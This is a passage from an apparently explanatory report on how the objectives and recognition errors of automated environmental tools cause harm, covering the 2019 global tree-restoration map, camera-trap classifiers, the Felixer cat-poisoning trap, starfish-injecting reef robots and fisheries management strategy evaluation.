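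The second stage changes the objective. It excludes all grassland, savanna, shrubland and tundra because adding trees there would likely damage wildlife, water supplies or the climate. It also excludes northern forests because trees are darker than snow and absorb more sunlight, which can warm the climate more than the stored carbon cools it. Someone who cared only about carbon could accept the first stage and reject most of the second, so the claim that the estimate was "approximately five times too large" depends partly on what people want from the land.

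Lewis, Mitchard and colleagues (2019) scaled four other estimates to 900 million hectares and got an average of 103 gigatonnes, close to Veldman and colleagues' figure after the soil correction. Bastin and colleagues objected that three of the four are for land with at least 10% tree cover, not full canopy, and that applying them to the right area would nearly double the result.

They also defended their original total with a new calculation. They estimated that restored land would hold between 206 and 349 gigatonnes of carbon, depending on how much canopy they assumed an average forest has, then subtracted the 73 gigatonnes already there. This gave a range of 133 to 276, whose midpoint, 205, matches the original figure. The match is weak support for that figure because the first calculation multiplied areas by carbon densities without subtracting existing carbon. Its result is almost the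 same as the lowest new total before subtraction, 206, which falls to 133 once the existing carbon is subtracted.

The comparison of the 205 gigatonnes with past emissions was also wrong. The paper compared the figure with the roughly 300 gigatonnes of extra carbon now in the air, and the press release concluded that new forests could capture two thirds of human emissions. But people have emitted about 600 gigatonnes, as Friedlingstein, Allen and colleagues (2019) pointed out, and oceans and land absorbed the rest. Even if the 205 gigatonnes were correct, it would be about a third of past emissions.

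The paper's abstract originally called tree restoration "our most effective climate change solution to date". In October 2019 the researchers changed this to "one of the most effective carbon drawdown solutions". In May 2020 they published a formal correction, *Erratum for the Report* (Bastin, Finegold and colleagues, 2020), covering three points. Legal Planet's *Trees Will Not Solve Climate Change* quotes two of them, that the original claim about effectiveness "was incorrect" and that the text might have given the impression that trees could capture two thirds of all emissions. The corrected paper still gives 0.9 billion hectares and 205 gigatonnes.

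### What trees do to old grassland

Savannas and grasslands existed millions of years before humans. Many of their plants need full sunlight and survive fire by resprouting from underground roots and storage organs. When a closed canopy forms, the shade kills the grasses and flowers, and animals that depend on open ground lose their habitat. Veldman and colleagues write that forests planted on such land have fewer species than the communities they replace. People also lose grazing land and places to hunt.

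Carbon stored in planted trees is more vulnerable to fire than carbon stored in grassland. Grassland keeps much of its carbon in the soil (86% in humid tropical savannas), where fire does little damage to it. Carbon in tree trunks can return to the air in one bad fire season, and planting the trees can make fires more severe.

How tree planting affects water depends on which trees people plant and how densely. Sheil, Bargués-Tobella and colleagues (2019), in *Forest restoration*, note that fast-growing plantations of a single species can drain groundwater and worsen local water shortages. Suitable trees at the right density can help rain soak into the ground, and large forests can increase rainfall downwind. The 2019 model used rainfall to predict tree cover but did not include how trees affect rainfall and groundwater.

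The evidence in this dispute is much more precise about carbon than about wildlife. Veldman and colleagues give soil carbon in tonnes per hectare, but their table shows harm to species, water and forage only as up or down arrows. Their case for leaving savannas alone therefore rests more on well-understood ecology and earlier research they cite than on a measured number of species lost per hectare planted.

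Measuring success by carbon hides most of this damage. A plantation on savanna can store more carbon than the savanna did, at least until it burns, so the carbon score can rise while the ecosystem disappears. The restoration planner in the Atlantic Forest had a milder form of this problem, since its carbon-only version restored forest where forest belonged.

### Pledges and plantings

The largest known overlap between restoration schemes and open land is in Africa. Under the AFR100 initiative, African countries pledge to restore land through planting and natural regrowth. In *Conflation of reforestation with restoration is widespread* (2024), Kate Parr of the University of Liverpool and her colleagues found that 70.1 million of the 133.6 million hectares pledged were savanna, grassland or other non-forest land, according to The Point, a Gambian newspaper. Eighteen countries pledged more land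 than they naturally have as forest, so their pledges must include other land.

One cause is the definition of forest. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization counts land as forest if trees cover at least 10% of it and nobody farms or lives there. Many savannas meet this definition, so an official can classify a healthy savanna as a badly thinned forest.

An AFR100 spokesperson told The Verge that the study contained many inaccuracies, and that Gambia, one of eight countries the researchers had listed as naturally lacking forest, was not currently in the initiative. Some of the pledged hectares may also never be planted, and others may regrow naturally. But Down To Earth's *Threat to African tropical grasslands by misguided tree planting, study warns* reports that the researchers also looked at projects on the ground and found that tree planting was widespread outside forests.

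Bastin and colleagues' 2019 paper mentions AFR100 as an existing initiative, so their map did not create it. The map's influence is clearer in the campaigns to plant a trillion trees. In *Can trees solve the climate crisis?*, Sterman and Kapmeier (2020) write that the 2019 paper and its news coverage led to such plans. Legal Planet traces the idea from the researchers to the billionaire Marc Benioff and then to President Trump. These accounts connect the map to promises and publicity, but they do not identify a savanna that someone planted with trees because of the map, so its direct harm to ecosystems is plausible but unproven.

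The mistake did not depend on machine learning either. Grainger, Iverson and colleagues (2019) point out that studies from 1990, based largely on United Nations statistics, had already found room for 750 to 865 million hectares of new or restored forest in the tropics alone. The newer model added a figure for each square kilometre and each country, which makes an estimate much easier to act on.

### A smaller map

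In 2025, some of the critics helped make a replacement. In *Addressing critiques refines global estimates of reforestation potential for climate change mitigation*, Fesenmyer, Poor and colleagues, including Veldman, reviewed 89 maps published between 2011 and 2022 of places to regrow forest.

The review found no common standard for what belongs on such a map. Some mapmakers counted cropland as an opportunity, while others excluded it. The four global maps with basic safeguards each marked between 678 million and 2.5 billion hectares, but only 23 million hectares appeared on all four.

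The team's own map still uses the 2019 prediction, but only as one piece of evidence:

1. Land counts as potential forest if the 2019 model predicts at least 60% tree cover, a second model predicts closed forest, and both are fairly certain. About 2.4 billion hectares qualify.
2. Removing land that has burned repeatedly since 2002, apart from farmland, takes away 150 million hectares.
3. Removing existing forest, water, bare ground and permanent ice leaves 305 million.
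4. Removing cropland, towns, wetlands, peatland and places where darker ground would cancel the climate benefit leaves 195 million.

The resulting area is 71% to 92% smaller than the areas in the four earlier maps. It is about a ninth of the 1.7 billion hectares of land in the 2019 estimate, whose figure of 0.9 billion hectares measures only the canopy over that land. Regrowing forest on the whole new area would remove about 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for the first 30 years, roughly 5% of the world's emissions in 2022.

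Most of the reduction comes from the definition of forest. When the researchers lowered the threshold from 60% to 30% tree cover, included open forest and kept land that burns often, the available area rose to 1.1 billion hectares. The 2019 prediction can therefore support very different estimates of available land, depending on what people count as forest.

The team also measured how much of the 195 million hectares would meet other aims.

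| Additional condition | Million hectares |
|---|---|
| Close to existing forest, where wildlife benefits most | 161 |
| Low risk of conflict with poor rural communities | 158 |
| Country with strong individual rights | 121 |
| Country with secure land ownership | 116 |
| Country with a national restoration goal | 106 |
| Floodplain or moderate slope, where trees help water quality | 71 |
| Legally protected area | 6.3 |
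| All of the above | 0.5 |

No single ranking of land by carbon or tree cover could represent all these aims, because they are mostly best met in different places. Some pairs of aims can be met in the same place. For example, 83% of the area is close to existing forest, where trees often return without planting.

About 98 million people live on the land included in the new map, and much of that land is probably pasture. Delzeit, Pongratz and colleagues (2019) raised the same objection to the first map, and would have cut its carbon total by 57% to spare grazing land. The new map's cautious rules also exclude some land that could be restored, including poor cropland that could become forest again and naturally open woodland that has lost trees. In Carbon Brief's *Why the global area for regrowing trees is 71% smaller than thought* (2025), the researchers say they chose to err on the side of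 caution and that good opportunities exist beyond their map.

### Six years of correction

Veldman and colleagues submitted their critical comment on 19 July 2019, two weeks after the paper appeared, and the journal published it in October. Correcting the paper's boldest wording took less than a year, but replacing the map with one that addressed the main criticisms took almost six years.

The critics could work so quickly because Bastin and colleagues had published their map, areas and carbon densities. Anyone could multiply the areas by the carbon densities and see that soil carbon was wrong, or look up Yellowstone on the map. A company that sold planting advice from a private model would not have to let outsiders make these checks.

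Openness did less to correct the objective. The erratum dealt with claims about climate change and emissions. The disagreement over savannas continued because the researchers could truthfully say that they had only predicted where trees can grow. Campaigners, journalists and officials had turned the prediction into a target, and no journal can require them to publish a correction. More than four years after the critics' comments, AFR100's pledges still included over 70 million hectares of open land, by Parr and colleagues' disputed count. Trees planted on a savanna in 2019 would have had almost six years to grow before the new map appeared.

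## Do recognition errors cause harm when machines count or kill animals?

Planting trees on a savanna takes years, so people have time to notice a mistake and stop, but a machine that recognises and poisons animals acts almost at once, usually with nobody watching. Poisoning the wrong animal is a malfunction, but the objective affects which mistakes the machine makes, because someone has to decide how many native animals to risk for each additional pest killed. Programs that only count animals make similar mistakes, which do harm when they mislead the people who decide what to protect.

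### Recognising the place instead of the animal

A camera trap stays in one spot, so thousands of its pictures share a background. If most training pictures from one camera show coyotes, a program can reduce its loss by learning to associate that camera's rocks and bushes with coyotes. It will still do well on new pictures from the same camera, but that association won't help it recognize coyotes in other places.

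Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured how much less accurately a program identifies animals at sites it was not trained on. They took pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, trained the program on ten of them, and tested it on pictures from nine new sites and from other days at the original ten. The species were the same and appeared in similar proportions. The program mislabelled 19% of animals at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones.

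When the researchers cropped the pictures to show little except the animal, the error rate fell to 8% at familiar sites and 20% at new ones, so cluttered backgrounds had caused a large share of the errors. But the program still did worse at new sites, where the lighting, the camera and its angle could also differ.

A new region is harder still because it has species the program has never seen. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) report in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* that accuracy there sometimes "falls off catastrophically". They proposed using a general detector to find the animal and a second program, trained on a smaller set of local pictures, to identify it.

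Many surveys now do something similar. The Warddeken rangers use MegaDetector to discard empty pictures, and people still check the results, according to Eco News' *Rangers reimagine AI in wildlife monitoring* (2026). The Quoin's *Building an AI workflow for camera trap surveys* describes a 2025 switch in Tasmania from a global tool to a classifier that the University of Tasmania had trained on 2.5 million images to recognise local animals.

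Newer software has not removed the problem, as Tabak's results from Malawi showed. *WildIng* (2026) proposes a model meant to work across regions, and still tests it on the 2018 pictures, along with pictures from the Serengeti in Tanzania.

A loss function that counts every picture equally, like the one in the example of deer and lynx, also makes a program more likely to mislabel rare species in doubtful pictures. Suppose a lynx is ten times as likely as a bobcat to produce a certain blurred shape, but the training pictures contain 100 bobcats for every lynx. The chance that the shape is a lynx is 10/(10 + 100), or about 9%, so answering "bobcat" leads to the fewest errors. A program that always answers this way will miss most of the blurred lynx in a survey, even where lynx are common.

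### From a wrong label to a wrong decision

Small error rates can greatly affect occupancy estimates. Suppose a program mistakes another animal for a rare wallaby in one picture out of 1,000. If a camera takes 1,000 pictures at a site without wallabies, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false wallaby record is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The true chance is probably lower because real errors tend to cluster, as when a camera photographs the same confusing animal ten times in a row. But a longer survey still produces more false records.

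The next example uses 100 sites to follow a wallaby population as it declines. The program finds wallabies at 75% of the sites where they live and falsely reports them at 5% of the others.

| | Sites with wallabies | Correct records | False records | Sites reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 20 | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| After a decline | 5 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| After extinction | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

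The first survey looks accurate because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. After that, the program understates the decline. If the agency plans to start captive breeding when the wallaby is down to five sites, it will wait while the last five populations die out and start only when there are no wallabies left to catch.

The opposite mistake is possible too. If the program missed every wallaby at a site, a planner could open that site to logging.

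Standard occupancy models use repeated visits to correct for animals that a survey missed, but they assume that every recorded animal was really there. To remove false records, a person can check every picture that the program labels as the rare species, since there are usually few of them. This does not find the wallabies that the program labelled as something else, so people also need to check a sample of the other pictures.

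### How a Felixer picks out a cat

Feral cats contributed to most of the 30 native mammal extinctions in Australia since European settlement. The Felixer is a solar-powered box that stands beside a track and squirts gel containing the poison sodium fluoroacetate (1080) onto passing cats, which lick it off when they groom. According to *Feral cat management tool*, each unit holds 20 cartridges, resets itself after firing and photographs everything that crosses its beams. People choose the site and settings and can look at the photographs later, but the unit fires without human approval.

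Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?*, describe how the older models identify a target with four lidar sensors, which measure distance with a laser. The device fires if:

- the animal breaks two of the beams at the same time and at about the same distance;
- it does not break the top beam, as a taller animal would;
- it does not block the bottom beam for longer than a walking cat's legs would;
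- it moves at about the average speed of a cat or a fox.

Older models have a "conservative" and a "standard" mode, which differ in how strict the rules are. Newer models add a camera and a trained recogniser.

Several field trials have tested the Felixer grooming trap. Moseby, McGregor and Read (2020), in *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats*, put 20 devices in a fenced paddock in South Australia for six weeks. Pedler, Read and colleagues (2024), in *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps*, used up to nine at a time for 30 months in Sturt National Park, in the desert of New South Wales. Wayne, Maxwell and colleagues (2023), in *Felixer grooming trap trials for conservation in the jarrah forest*, tested the device in Western Australia. Rickards and colleagues tested it in Tasmania with the poison switched off, so it only recorded which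 animals it would have sprayed.

| Place | Cats targeted | Other animals and objects targeted |
|---|---|---|
| South Australia | 33 of 43 passes (77%) | None of 1,024 passes |
| Sturt National Park | 292 of 1,144 passes (26%) | 11 of about 16,280 passes |
| Jarrah forest, conservative mode | 31% | 0.02% |
| Jarrah forest, standard mode | 42% | 0.7% |
| Tasmania, no poison | 48% | Tasmanian devils 23%, common wombats 12%, quolls under 0.2% |

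In most of these places, the usual error was to let a cat go. Some cats crouched, or crossed the beams at an angle. Pedler and colleagues think the rate fell after the early trials because the manufacturer had made the software more cautious.

A shot does not always kill either. In Sturt, nine shots at cats with satellite collars killed six cats. In the main part of that trial, the researchers knew of 24 cases in which a cat survived being fired at, 18 of them because staff had not loaded enough cartridges. After one of these empty shots, a collared male lived near other Felixers for at least nine months without walking in front of one again.

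The devices still seem to reduce cat numbers. Moseby and colleagues estimate that their devices killed nearly two thirds of the cats in the paddock, which no new cats could enter. In Sturt, cameras detected cats less than half as often in the area with Felixers as outside it, although the trial compared only one area with Felixers and one without. In the jarrah forest, where new cats could quickly move in, detections fell significantly at only one of four sites.

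### Averages that hide the devils

Pedler and colleagues report that the device correctly left 99.93% of non-target passes alone. This average is less reassuring than it sounds, because about 70% of those passes were vehicles, wind-blown objects or small rodents, which look nothing like a cat to the sensors. The error rate for red kangaroos was 0.7%, about ten times the average. In Tasmania, the device could target almost a quarter of the devils and still have an excellent average if enough mice and cars went past.

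Tasmanian devils are endangered marsupials similar to cats in size, shape and walk. The device targeted only one of 507 passing spotted-tailed quolls and none of 154 eastern quolls, although Rickards and colleagues had also expected trouble with these smaller relatives of the devil. Quolls were probably spared because they have short legs and often run. The researchers used a less cautious setting for nearly all of the trial, so they could not tell whether the more cautious one would have spared the devils.

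Harm also depends on the dose. The poison's LD50, the dose that kills half of the animals that swallow it, is 4.2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for devils. A cartridge holds 8 milligrams and the smallest independent devils weigh about 2.5 kilograms, so one cartridge contains roughly three quarters of their LD50, enough to kill some of them. An adult would probably survive a single hit but could become too ill to feed or defend itself.

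The danger to kangaroos varies widely by species. Pedler and colleagues calculate that a 25-kilogram red kangaroo would need ten cartridges to reach the LD50. Rickards and colleagues give an LD50 of 0.29 milligrams per kilogram for eastern grey kangaroos, which implies that an animal of up to about 28 kilograms would reach it with one cartridge if it licked off all the gel. In their trial, the device targeted 3 of 45 passing eastern greys. The sample is small, but it shows why a safe result for one kangaroo species does not carry over to another.

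A trained camera may do better. In Sturt, the AI model fired at 44% of cats and at nothing else, but it was in use for only 601 nights. The older models made 11 wrong shots in 4,723 nights, and at that rate a device would have about a one in four chance of making none in 601 nights. The Australian Wildlife Conservancy, which helped develop the AI model, says it learns from pictures to tell cats from local species. It could therefore have the same trouble in new places as the programs that label camera-trap pictures, and Rickards and colleagues recommend testing it on devils before use.

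John Read, chief executive of the company that develops the Felixer, co-wrote the South Australian, Sturt and Tasmanian studies. The Tasmanian study nevertheless reported the device's worst result.

### Why rare targets lead to many wrong kills

Even a very accurate device can hit many of the wrong animals when its target is rare. Suppose 1,000 animals pass a device meant to kill cats, and 10 of them are cats. The device fires at 95% of cats and 1% of other animals. It hits 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 cats and 0.01 × 990 = 9.9 other animals, so about half the animals it hits are not cats.

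Making the device better at spotting cats hardly helps, since even a perfect hit rate would add only half a cat. Cutting the error rate on other animals from 1% to 0.1% leaves one animal harmed by mistake for every nine or ten cats.

In Sturt, only 10 of the 303 animals that the Felixers fired at were non-target animals, because errors were very rare and cats were common. In Tasmania, at the measured firing rates, devils would make up about a third of the animals sprayed if devils and cats passed equally often, and half if devils passed twice as often as cats.

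A safety standard set as a percentage can still allow many wrong shots. Before their trial, Moseby and colleagues set a goal of more than 60% for targets and less than 5% for non-targets. If the 5% refers to passes, a device could have met the goal while firing at non-targets 51 times, more often than theirs fired at cats. In the trial, theirs never fired at a non-target.

### What the firing threshold says about values

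A recogniser usually produces a probability, such as an 80% chance that the animal is a cat. Someone has to choose the probability at which the device fires. If a wrong kill is c times as bad as a missed cat, firing does more good than harm when

p > c/(1 + c),

where p is the probability that the animal is a cat. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is also the threshold that makes the fewest errors overall. If a wrong kill is 9 times as bad, it is 90%, and if it is 99 times as bad, it is 99%. The threshold is therefore part of the objective, even if the person who set it thought of it as a technical detail.

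In Sturt, switching the Felixer from conservative to standard mode raised the share of cats it fired at from about 21% to 41%, and the share of kangaroos from 0.4% to 2.3%. Cats and kangaroos passed about equally often, so standard mode fired at roughly 11 more cats for each additional kangaroo. Conservative mode was the better choice only if spraying a kangaroo was worse than missing 11 cats. That is hard to defend for red kangaroos, because one dose would barely affect them, while each missed cat goes on killing native animals. The state's parks service had required conservative mode for the first 24 months as a condition of the trial.

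Standard mode has a worse trade-off where cats are scarce. If 100 native animals passed for every cat in the jarrah forest, it would hit about six more native animals for each additional cat. Wayne and colleagues still consider both modes safe there, because the species that the device misidentified tolerate 1080 well and groom less compulsively than cats. But where devils pass as often as cats, an animal that the Tasmanian settings identify as a target has only a 68% chance of being a cat. Firing would then make sense only if poisoning a devil were less than about twice as bad as missing a cat.

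The rarer the animal at risk, the worse a wrong kill is and the higher the threshold should be. But the cats may also be eating that species, which makes missing a cat worse and is a reason to lower the threshold.

Both kinds of error happened in a fenced sanctuary in Sturt, where managers protect bilbies, a threatened marsupial, from cats. A young cat got in and walked past the Felixers six times before one fired and killed it. A Felixer in standard mode also fired at a bilby. One cartridge holds about two thirds of the dose that would kill half of average-sized adult bilbies. No threshold could have removed both risks, so a manager there would do better to use a more accurate recogniser or a method that harms bilbies less.

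Some wind farms use cameras and recognition software to stop a turbine when an eagle approaches. Here, by contrast, a miss is worse than a false alarm, because it can kill the bird, while a false alarm loses only a little electricity. Suppose each stop costs $50, people value an eagle's life at $50,000, and an eagle near a running turbine has a 1% chance of being hit. If the bird is an eagle, leaving the turbine running has an expected cost of $500, so the turbine should stop whenever the chance of an eagle exceeds 10%. If eagles were so rare that people valued each at $500,000, the threshold would fall to 1%. A system tuned to make the fewest labelling errors would use a 50% threshold, so it would leave the turbine running for a bird with a 40% chance of being an eagle.

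Devices that only raise an alarm can also use a low threshold, because a false alert wastes someone's time but does not poison anything. Perreira (2026) reports that ten AI camera traps at Queensland's Curramore sanctuary send alerts within minutes when a fox or feral cat appears.

### Robots that inject starfish

Crown-of-thorns starfish eat coral, and an outbreak can destroy 90% of the living coral on a reef. Queensland University of Technology built a swimming robot, COTSbot, to find the starfish and inject them with bile salts, which kill them in less than a day.

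The starfish-killing robot's first recogniser was a random forest. *Robotic detection and tracking of Crown-of-Thorns starfish* (Dayoub, Dunbabin and Corke, 2015) describes a laboratory test of this recogniser, in which a robotic arm moved a camera over life-size pictures of starfish on a reef. In the first reef trials, a cable connected the robot to a boat and researchers approved every injection, according to Cosmos' *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish*. Later they let the robot work alone while they watched.

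COTSbot's designers put avoiding wrong injections first. Gizmodo reports that the robot was to inject only when its identification was certain, and to photograph doubtful cases for a person to check. This meant it would miss more starfish, but IEEE Spectrum's *Poison-Injecting Robot Submarine Assassinates Sea Stars to Save Coral Reefs* (2015) explains that human divers would deal with those the robots left behind.

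A smaller successor, RangerBot, followed in 2018. QUT's *Robot reef protector sees a new way to check Great Barrier Reef* (2018) gives its accuracy as 99.4% but does not separate misses from wrong identifications. Smithsonian magazine's *Sea-Star Murdering Robots Are Deployed in the Great Barrier Reef* gives the same figure for COTSbot, as the share of starfish the robot recognised. On that reading, the figure does not measure how often the robot mistakes other animals for starfish. If it instead means the share of all objects labelled correctly, it could be misleading where starfish are rare. If only one object in 1,000 were a starfish, a robot that never injected anything would be 99.9% accurate, while a robot that was 99.4% accurate would make six errors.

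QUT says the injection is harmless to everything else on the reef. If that also holds for an animal injected by mistake, a wrong identification would do much less harm than it does with 1080. Neither the university's announcement nor its project page, *Eliminating invasive reef species*, includes a count of wrong injections on a real reef, so the evidence for these robots is much weaker than for the Felixer.

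People still kill crown-of-thorns starfish by hand. The Great Barrier Reef Foundation's *Crown-of-Thorns Starfish Control Innovation Program Synthesis & Impact Report* (2025) describes five or six vessels with more than 100 trained crew, who inject the starfish. The program uses robotics and AI to find starfish and the scars they leave on coral, so that managers know where to send the crews. *A Real-time Edge-AI System for Reef Surveys* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector built for a similar purpose, to help experts spot starfish during surveys.

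The detection threshold should also change with the job. A robot that kills starfish needs to avoid wrong injections, but a false alarm from a survey system only sends a diver to look at a piece of coral. Misses are more serious, because each starfish can produce millions of offspring and outbreaks are easiest to control early, when the animals are few and hidden. A survey system that reused COTSbot's cautious setting would miss starfish to avoid false alarms that do little harm.

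### Poison baits and ordinary traps

Whether a Felixer's errors are acceptable depends on what managers would use instead. The usual alternatives for cats are poison baits, traps and shooting.

*Evaluating the efficacy of a landscape scale feral cat control program* estimates that baiting an area in Western Australia killed 85% of its cats in 2014, 36% in 2015 and 82% in 2016. These estimates are based on only 7 to 11 radio-collared cats each year. Cats prefer live prey, so baiting works poorly when there is plenty to hunt.

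Other animals often take the baits. Pedler and colleagues cite a study in Queensland in which cats ate 3.1% of the baits, while seven other kinds of mammal and four kinds of bird ate enough for a lethal dose. In a study at Sturt, foxes and wild dogs took none of the baits meant for them, and birds carried off 57.5%. These figures are shares of baits, so they can't be compared directly with the Felixer's errors per passing animal, but the gap is very large. Manufacturers can make baits more selective without electronics. *Assessing Risks to Non-Target Species during Poison Baiting Programs for Feral Cats* describes baits with the poison in a hard capsule inside the meat. Many native animals spit the capsule out because they gnaw their food, while a cat is more likely to swallow it.

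Leg-hold traps catch the wrong animals too. *Measuring the Welfare Impact of Soft-Catch Leg-Hold Trapping for Feral Cats* (Surtees, Calver and Mawson, 2019) studied 431 such animals from six sites over 18 years and found that birds were the most likely to be seriously injured. Unlike poisoning, trapping can be reversed if the animal is uninjured, because the trapper can release it.

The Felixer could also poison scavengers without its camera recording it. In Sturt, poisoned cats died 230 to 700 metres from the device, on open ground where scavengers could reach them. The poison does not break down readily in a carcass, and Pedler and colleagues call for tests of how much remains. Even if the device never mistook a devil for a cat, it could still poison a devil that ate a poisoned cat.

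Shooting lets a person identify each animal before firing. In August 2023, a professional shooter in Sturt cost 299 Australian dollars per cat removed. The Felixers cost between 274 and 597 dollars per cat fired at in July and August, and some of those cats may have survived. Unlike a shooter, Felixers can work all year and in any weather. But in devil country, where the device targeted almost one devil in four, a manager could use a shooter instead for about the same cost.

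## What can be tested before a system is used?

The Tasmanian trial of the Felixer revealed a danger to devils because the researchers recorded every animal the device would have sprayed. If they had counted only cats, the trial's 48% hit rate would have looked better than the results from Sturt or the jarrah forest. A test that scores a system on its own objective can show how well the system meets that objective, but not whether the objective is right. The land-buying planner would do very well in any test that counted hectares, and repeating the test in more landscapes would make its owners more confident without revealing the fault. Silvestro and colleagues found the fault because they also counted extinctions.

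A test needs a second measure, closer to the true goal, to expose a wrong objective. Testing an image recogniser at new sites is useful for finding malfunctions, but it won't expose a wrong objective if the score is still the share of pictures labelled correctly.

### How fisheries test a catch rule

Management strategy evaluation (MSE), the simulation method that many fisheries agencies already use, tests everything from the survey to the catch limit:

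1. Scientists build several simulated versions of the fishery, known as operating models. These differ on points that nobody knows for certain, such as how many fish die of natural causes.
2. The computer produces catch records and survey results from each simulated stock, with realistic errors.
3. A simulated assessment estimates the size of the stock from those records alone.
4. The candidate rule turns the estimate into a catch limit.
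5. The simulated fleet goes fishing, sometimes exceeds the limit, and changes the stock. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat for many years.
6. Scientists run each rule many times in every model and score it on several measures, using the actual simulated stock instead of the estimate.

A candidate rule for setting catch limits can be a simple formula or a neural network, because the test requires only the limits that the rule produces. ICCAT's *Atlantic Bluefin Tuna MSE* (2026), a summary that the Atlantic tuna commission generated with ChatGPT, lists a 2021 paper on an "A.I." candidate. In 2022, the commission chose a simpler rule that applies a fixed harvest rate to a smoothed average of ten measures of abundance.

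The method can also expose a poor proxy. *An evaluation of management strategies for Atlantic tuna stocks* simulated managing three stocks with different proxies for maximum sustainable yield. The choice of proxy affected success more than the frequency of assessments or the number of abundance measures did. The procedure met its goals for albacore and partly met them for bigeye, but was too cautious for skipjack.

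### Two harvest rules and one wrong number

Suppose scientists believe that the simple stock from the first section has K = 1,000 tonnes and r = 0.4, and it now holds 500 tonnes. One rule takes 100 tonnes every year, and another takes whatever is above 500 tonnes. In a simulator with those values, both rules yield 100 tonnes a year forever, so the test cannot distinguish between them.

The results are very different in a second simulator, where r is 0.2. The figures below are in tonnes, rounded to the nearest tonne.

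| Year | Stock at start, fixed catch | Growth | Catch | Stock left | Catch if 500 tonnes always remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 50 | 100 | 450 | 50 |
| 2 | 450 | 50 | 100 | 400 | 50 |
| 3 | 400 | 48 | 100 | 347 | 50 |
| 4 | 347 | 45 | 100 | 293 | 50 |
| 5 | 293 | 41 | 100 | 234 | 50 |
| 6 | 234 | 36 | 100 | 170 | 50 |
| 7 | 170 | 28 | 100 | 98 | 50 |
| 8 | 98 | 18 | 100 | 16 | 50 |
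| 9 | 16 | 3 | 19 | 0 | 50 |

The fixed catch wipes out the stock in the ninth year, while the other rule keeps yielding 50 tonnes a year. By then, the fixed catch has brought in 819 tonnes and the other rule 450. The other rule's total stays lower until year 17, so anyone choosing by total catch in a ten-year test would pick the rule that destroys the stock. Scoring the stock's survival separately would prevent this.

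The next test adds survey errors. If every survey overestimates the stock by 20%, the second rule leaves fewer fish than intended, but the stock settles at about 409 tonnes after each harvest and yields about 48 tonnes a year. The rule still works because it cuts the catch when the stock falls.

### The test of Pacific bluefin tuna

The spawning stock of Pacific bluefin tuna fell to 2% of its unfished level in 2009 and 2010, then recovered to over 20% by 2021 under strict catch limits. Two international commissions manage the species, one for each side of the Pacific. They asked the International Scientific Committee (ISC), which studies tuna in the North Pacific, to test long-term management rules.

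ISC's *Pacific Bluefin Tuna Management Strategy Evaluation* (2025) compared 16 rules in 20 operating models. The scientists ran each rule 100 times in each model, simulating 23 years per run. They discarded 22 of every 100 runs because some simulated assessments had failed and produced estimates of less than one fish, which left 1,560 runs per rule.

The commissions wanted a low risk of the stock falling below a set limit, fishing at or below a target level, steady catch limits, and large catches shared fairly between the two sides of the ocean. All 16 rules met the safety goal, which allowed at most a 20% chance of falling below the limit. No rule was best on every goal, because the rules that left the most fish in the water also allowed the smallest catches. ISC left the choice of rule to the managers because it depended on their priorities.

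The scientists then tested the rules against three less likely but plausible problems. Doubling the number of fish that crews throw back made little difference. Neither did an undetected improvement in the efficiency of the Taiwanese boats whose catch rates are the main measure of abundance. This kind of error had misled the cod assessors. Every rule had difficulty with the third problem, a drop of about 40% in the number of young fish for ten years.

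The rules reacted late because they responded only to the estimated spawning stock. Bluefin are fully mature at five, and the main abundance measure covers fish aged seven and over. With no recent measure of young fish, the simulated assessment tended to treat their number as average. Fleets therefore kept catching small tuna for years after the decline began. The rules eventually cut fishing, and the stock rebuilt.

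The rule the commissions chose was not one of the 16. It aims for a fishing level at which an average young fish produces, over its life, 27.5% of the spawning stock it would produce without fishing. A higher percentage means lighter fishing. According to ISC's draft *Report of the Pacific Bluefin Tuna Working Group* (2026), the scientists were concerned in March that no full simulation had tested the new proposals. They also reviewed the risk of the stock falling below 7.7% of its unfished size. That risk was under 10% for rules with targets above 30% and over 10% for rules with targets below 25%. The chosen target lies between these ranges.

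The text that the Joint IATTC and WCPFC-NC Working Group (2026), which serves both commissions, recommended in August sets the fishing level F by formula when the stock S is between 7.7% and 20% of its unfished size:

F = 0.30 + (0.725 − 0.30) × (S − 7.7)/(20 − 7.7).

Here F is the share of spawning potential that fishing removes. It is about 0.52 at S = 14, compared with 0.725 for a healthy stock.

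The eastern commission agreed to the strategy in early September (De Augustinis, 2026, *Pacific bluefin tuna will get some help*). Two versions were tested in November. Both passed under standard conditions but might not protect the stock if the number of young fish fell sharply, according to the Pacific news service PINA (2026, *Pacific bluefin tuna management plan passes scientific tests, but recruitment risks remain*). The western commission adopted the procedure anyway, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Ligaiula, 2026, *WCPFC23 adopts new management rules for Pacific bluefin tuna*).

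Testing had revealed the weakness and a promising remedy more than a year earlier. ISC reports that adding a measure of young fish to the assessment improved both safety and catches in additional simulations of the drop, as did a warning signal that led to earlier, gentler cuts. The scientists still want to check the new measure against their other data before adding it to the assessment. For now, a low trend in young fish is one of the signs that would prompt them to review the rule.

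### What safer designs cost

Simulation can only compare the candidates that designers supply. Designers can also try to limit the damage a candidate does when its objective is wrong, but each method has drawbacks.

Testers can score each objective separately. In the hardest fishery that Montealegre-Mora and colleagues simulated, the constant-mortality rule with the highest total reward let a rather large share of runs end in a crash, because its extra catch outweighed the penalty for near-extinction. The total alone would have hidden this, but the researchers also reported the share of runs that avoided near-extinction. Separate scores can also show which disputes affect the fish. In the bluefin test, changing the two sides' shares of the impact on the stock from 80:20 to 70:30 changed what each side caught and almost nothing else, so managers could settle that question as a matter of fairness.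 But without a single total, the computer can no longer pick the best option, so people have to agree on one.

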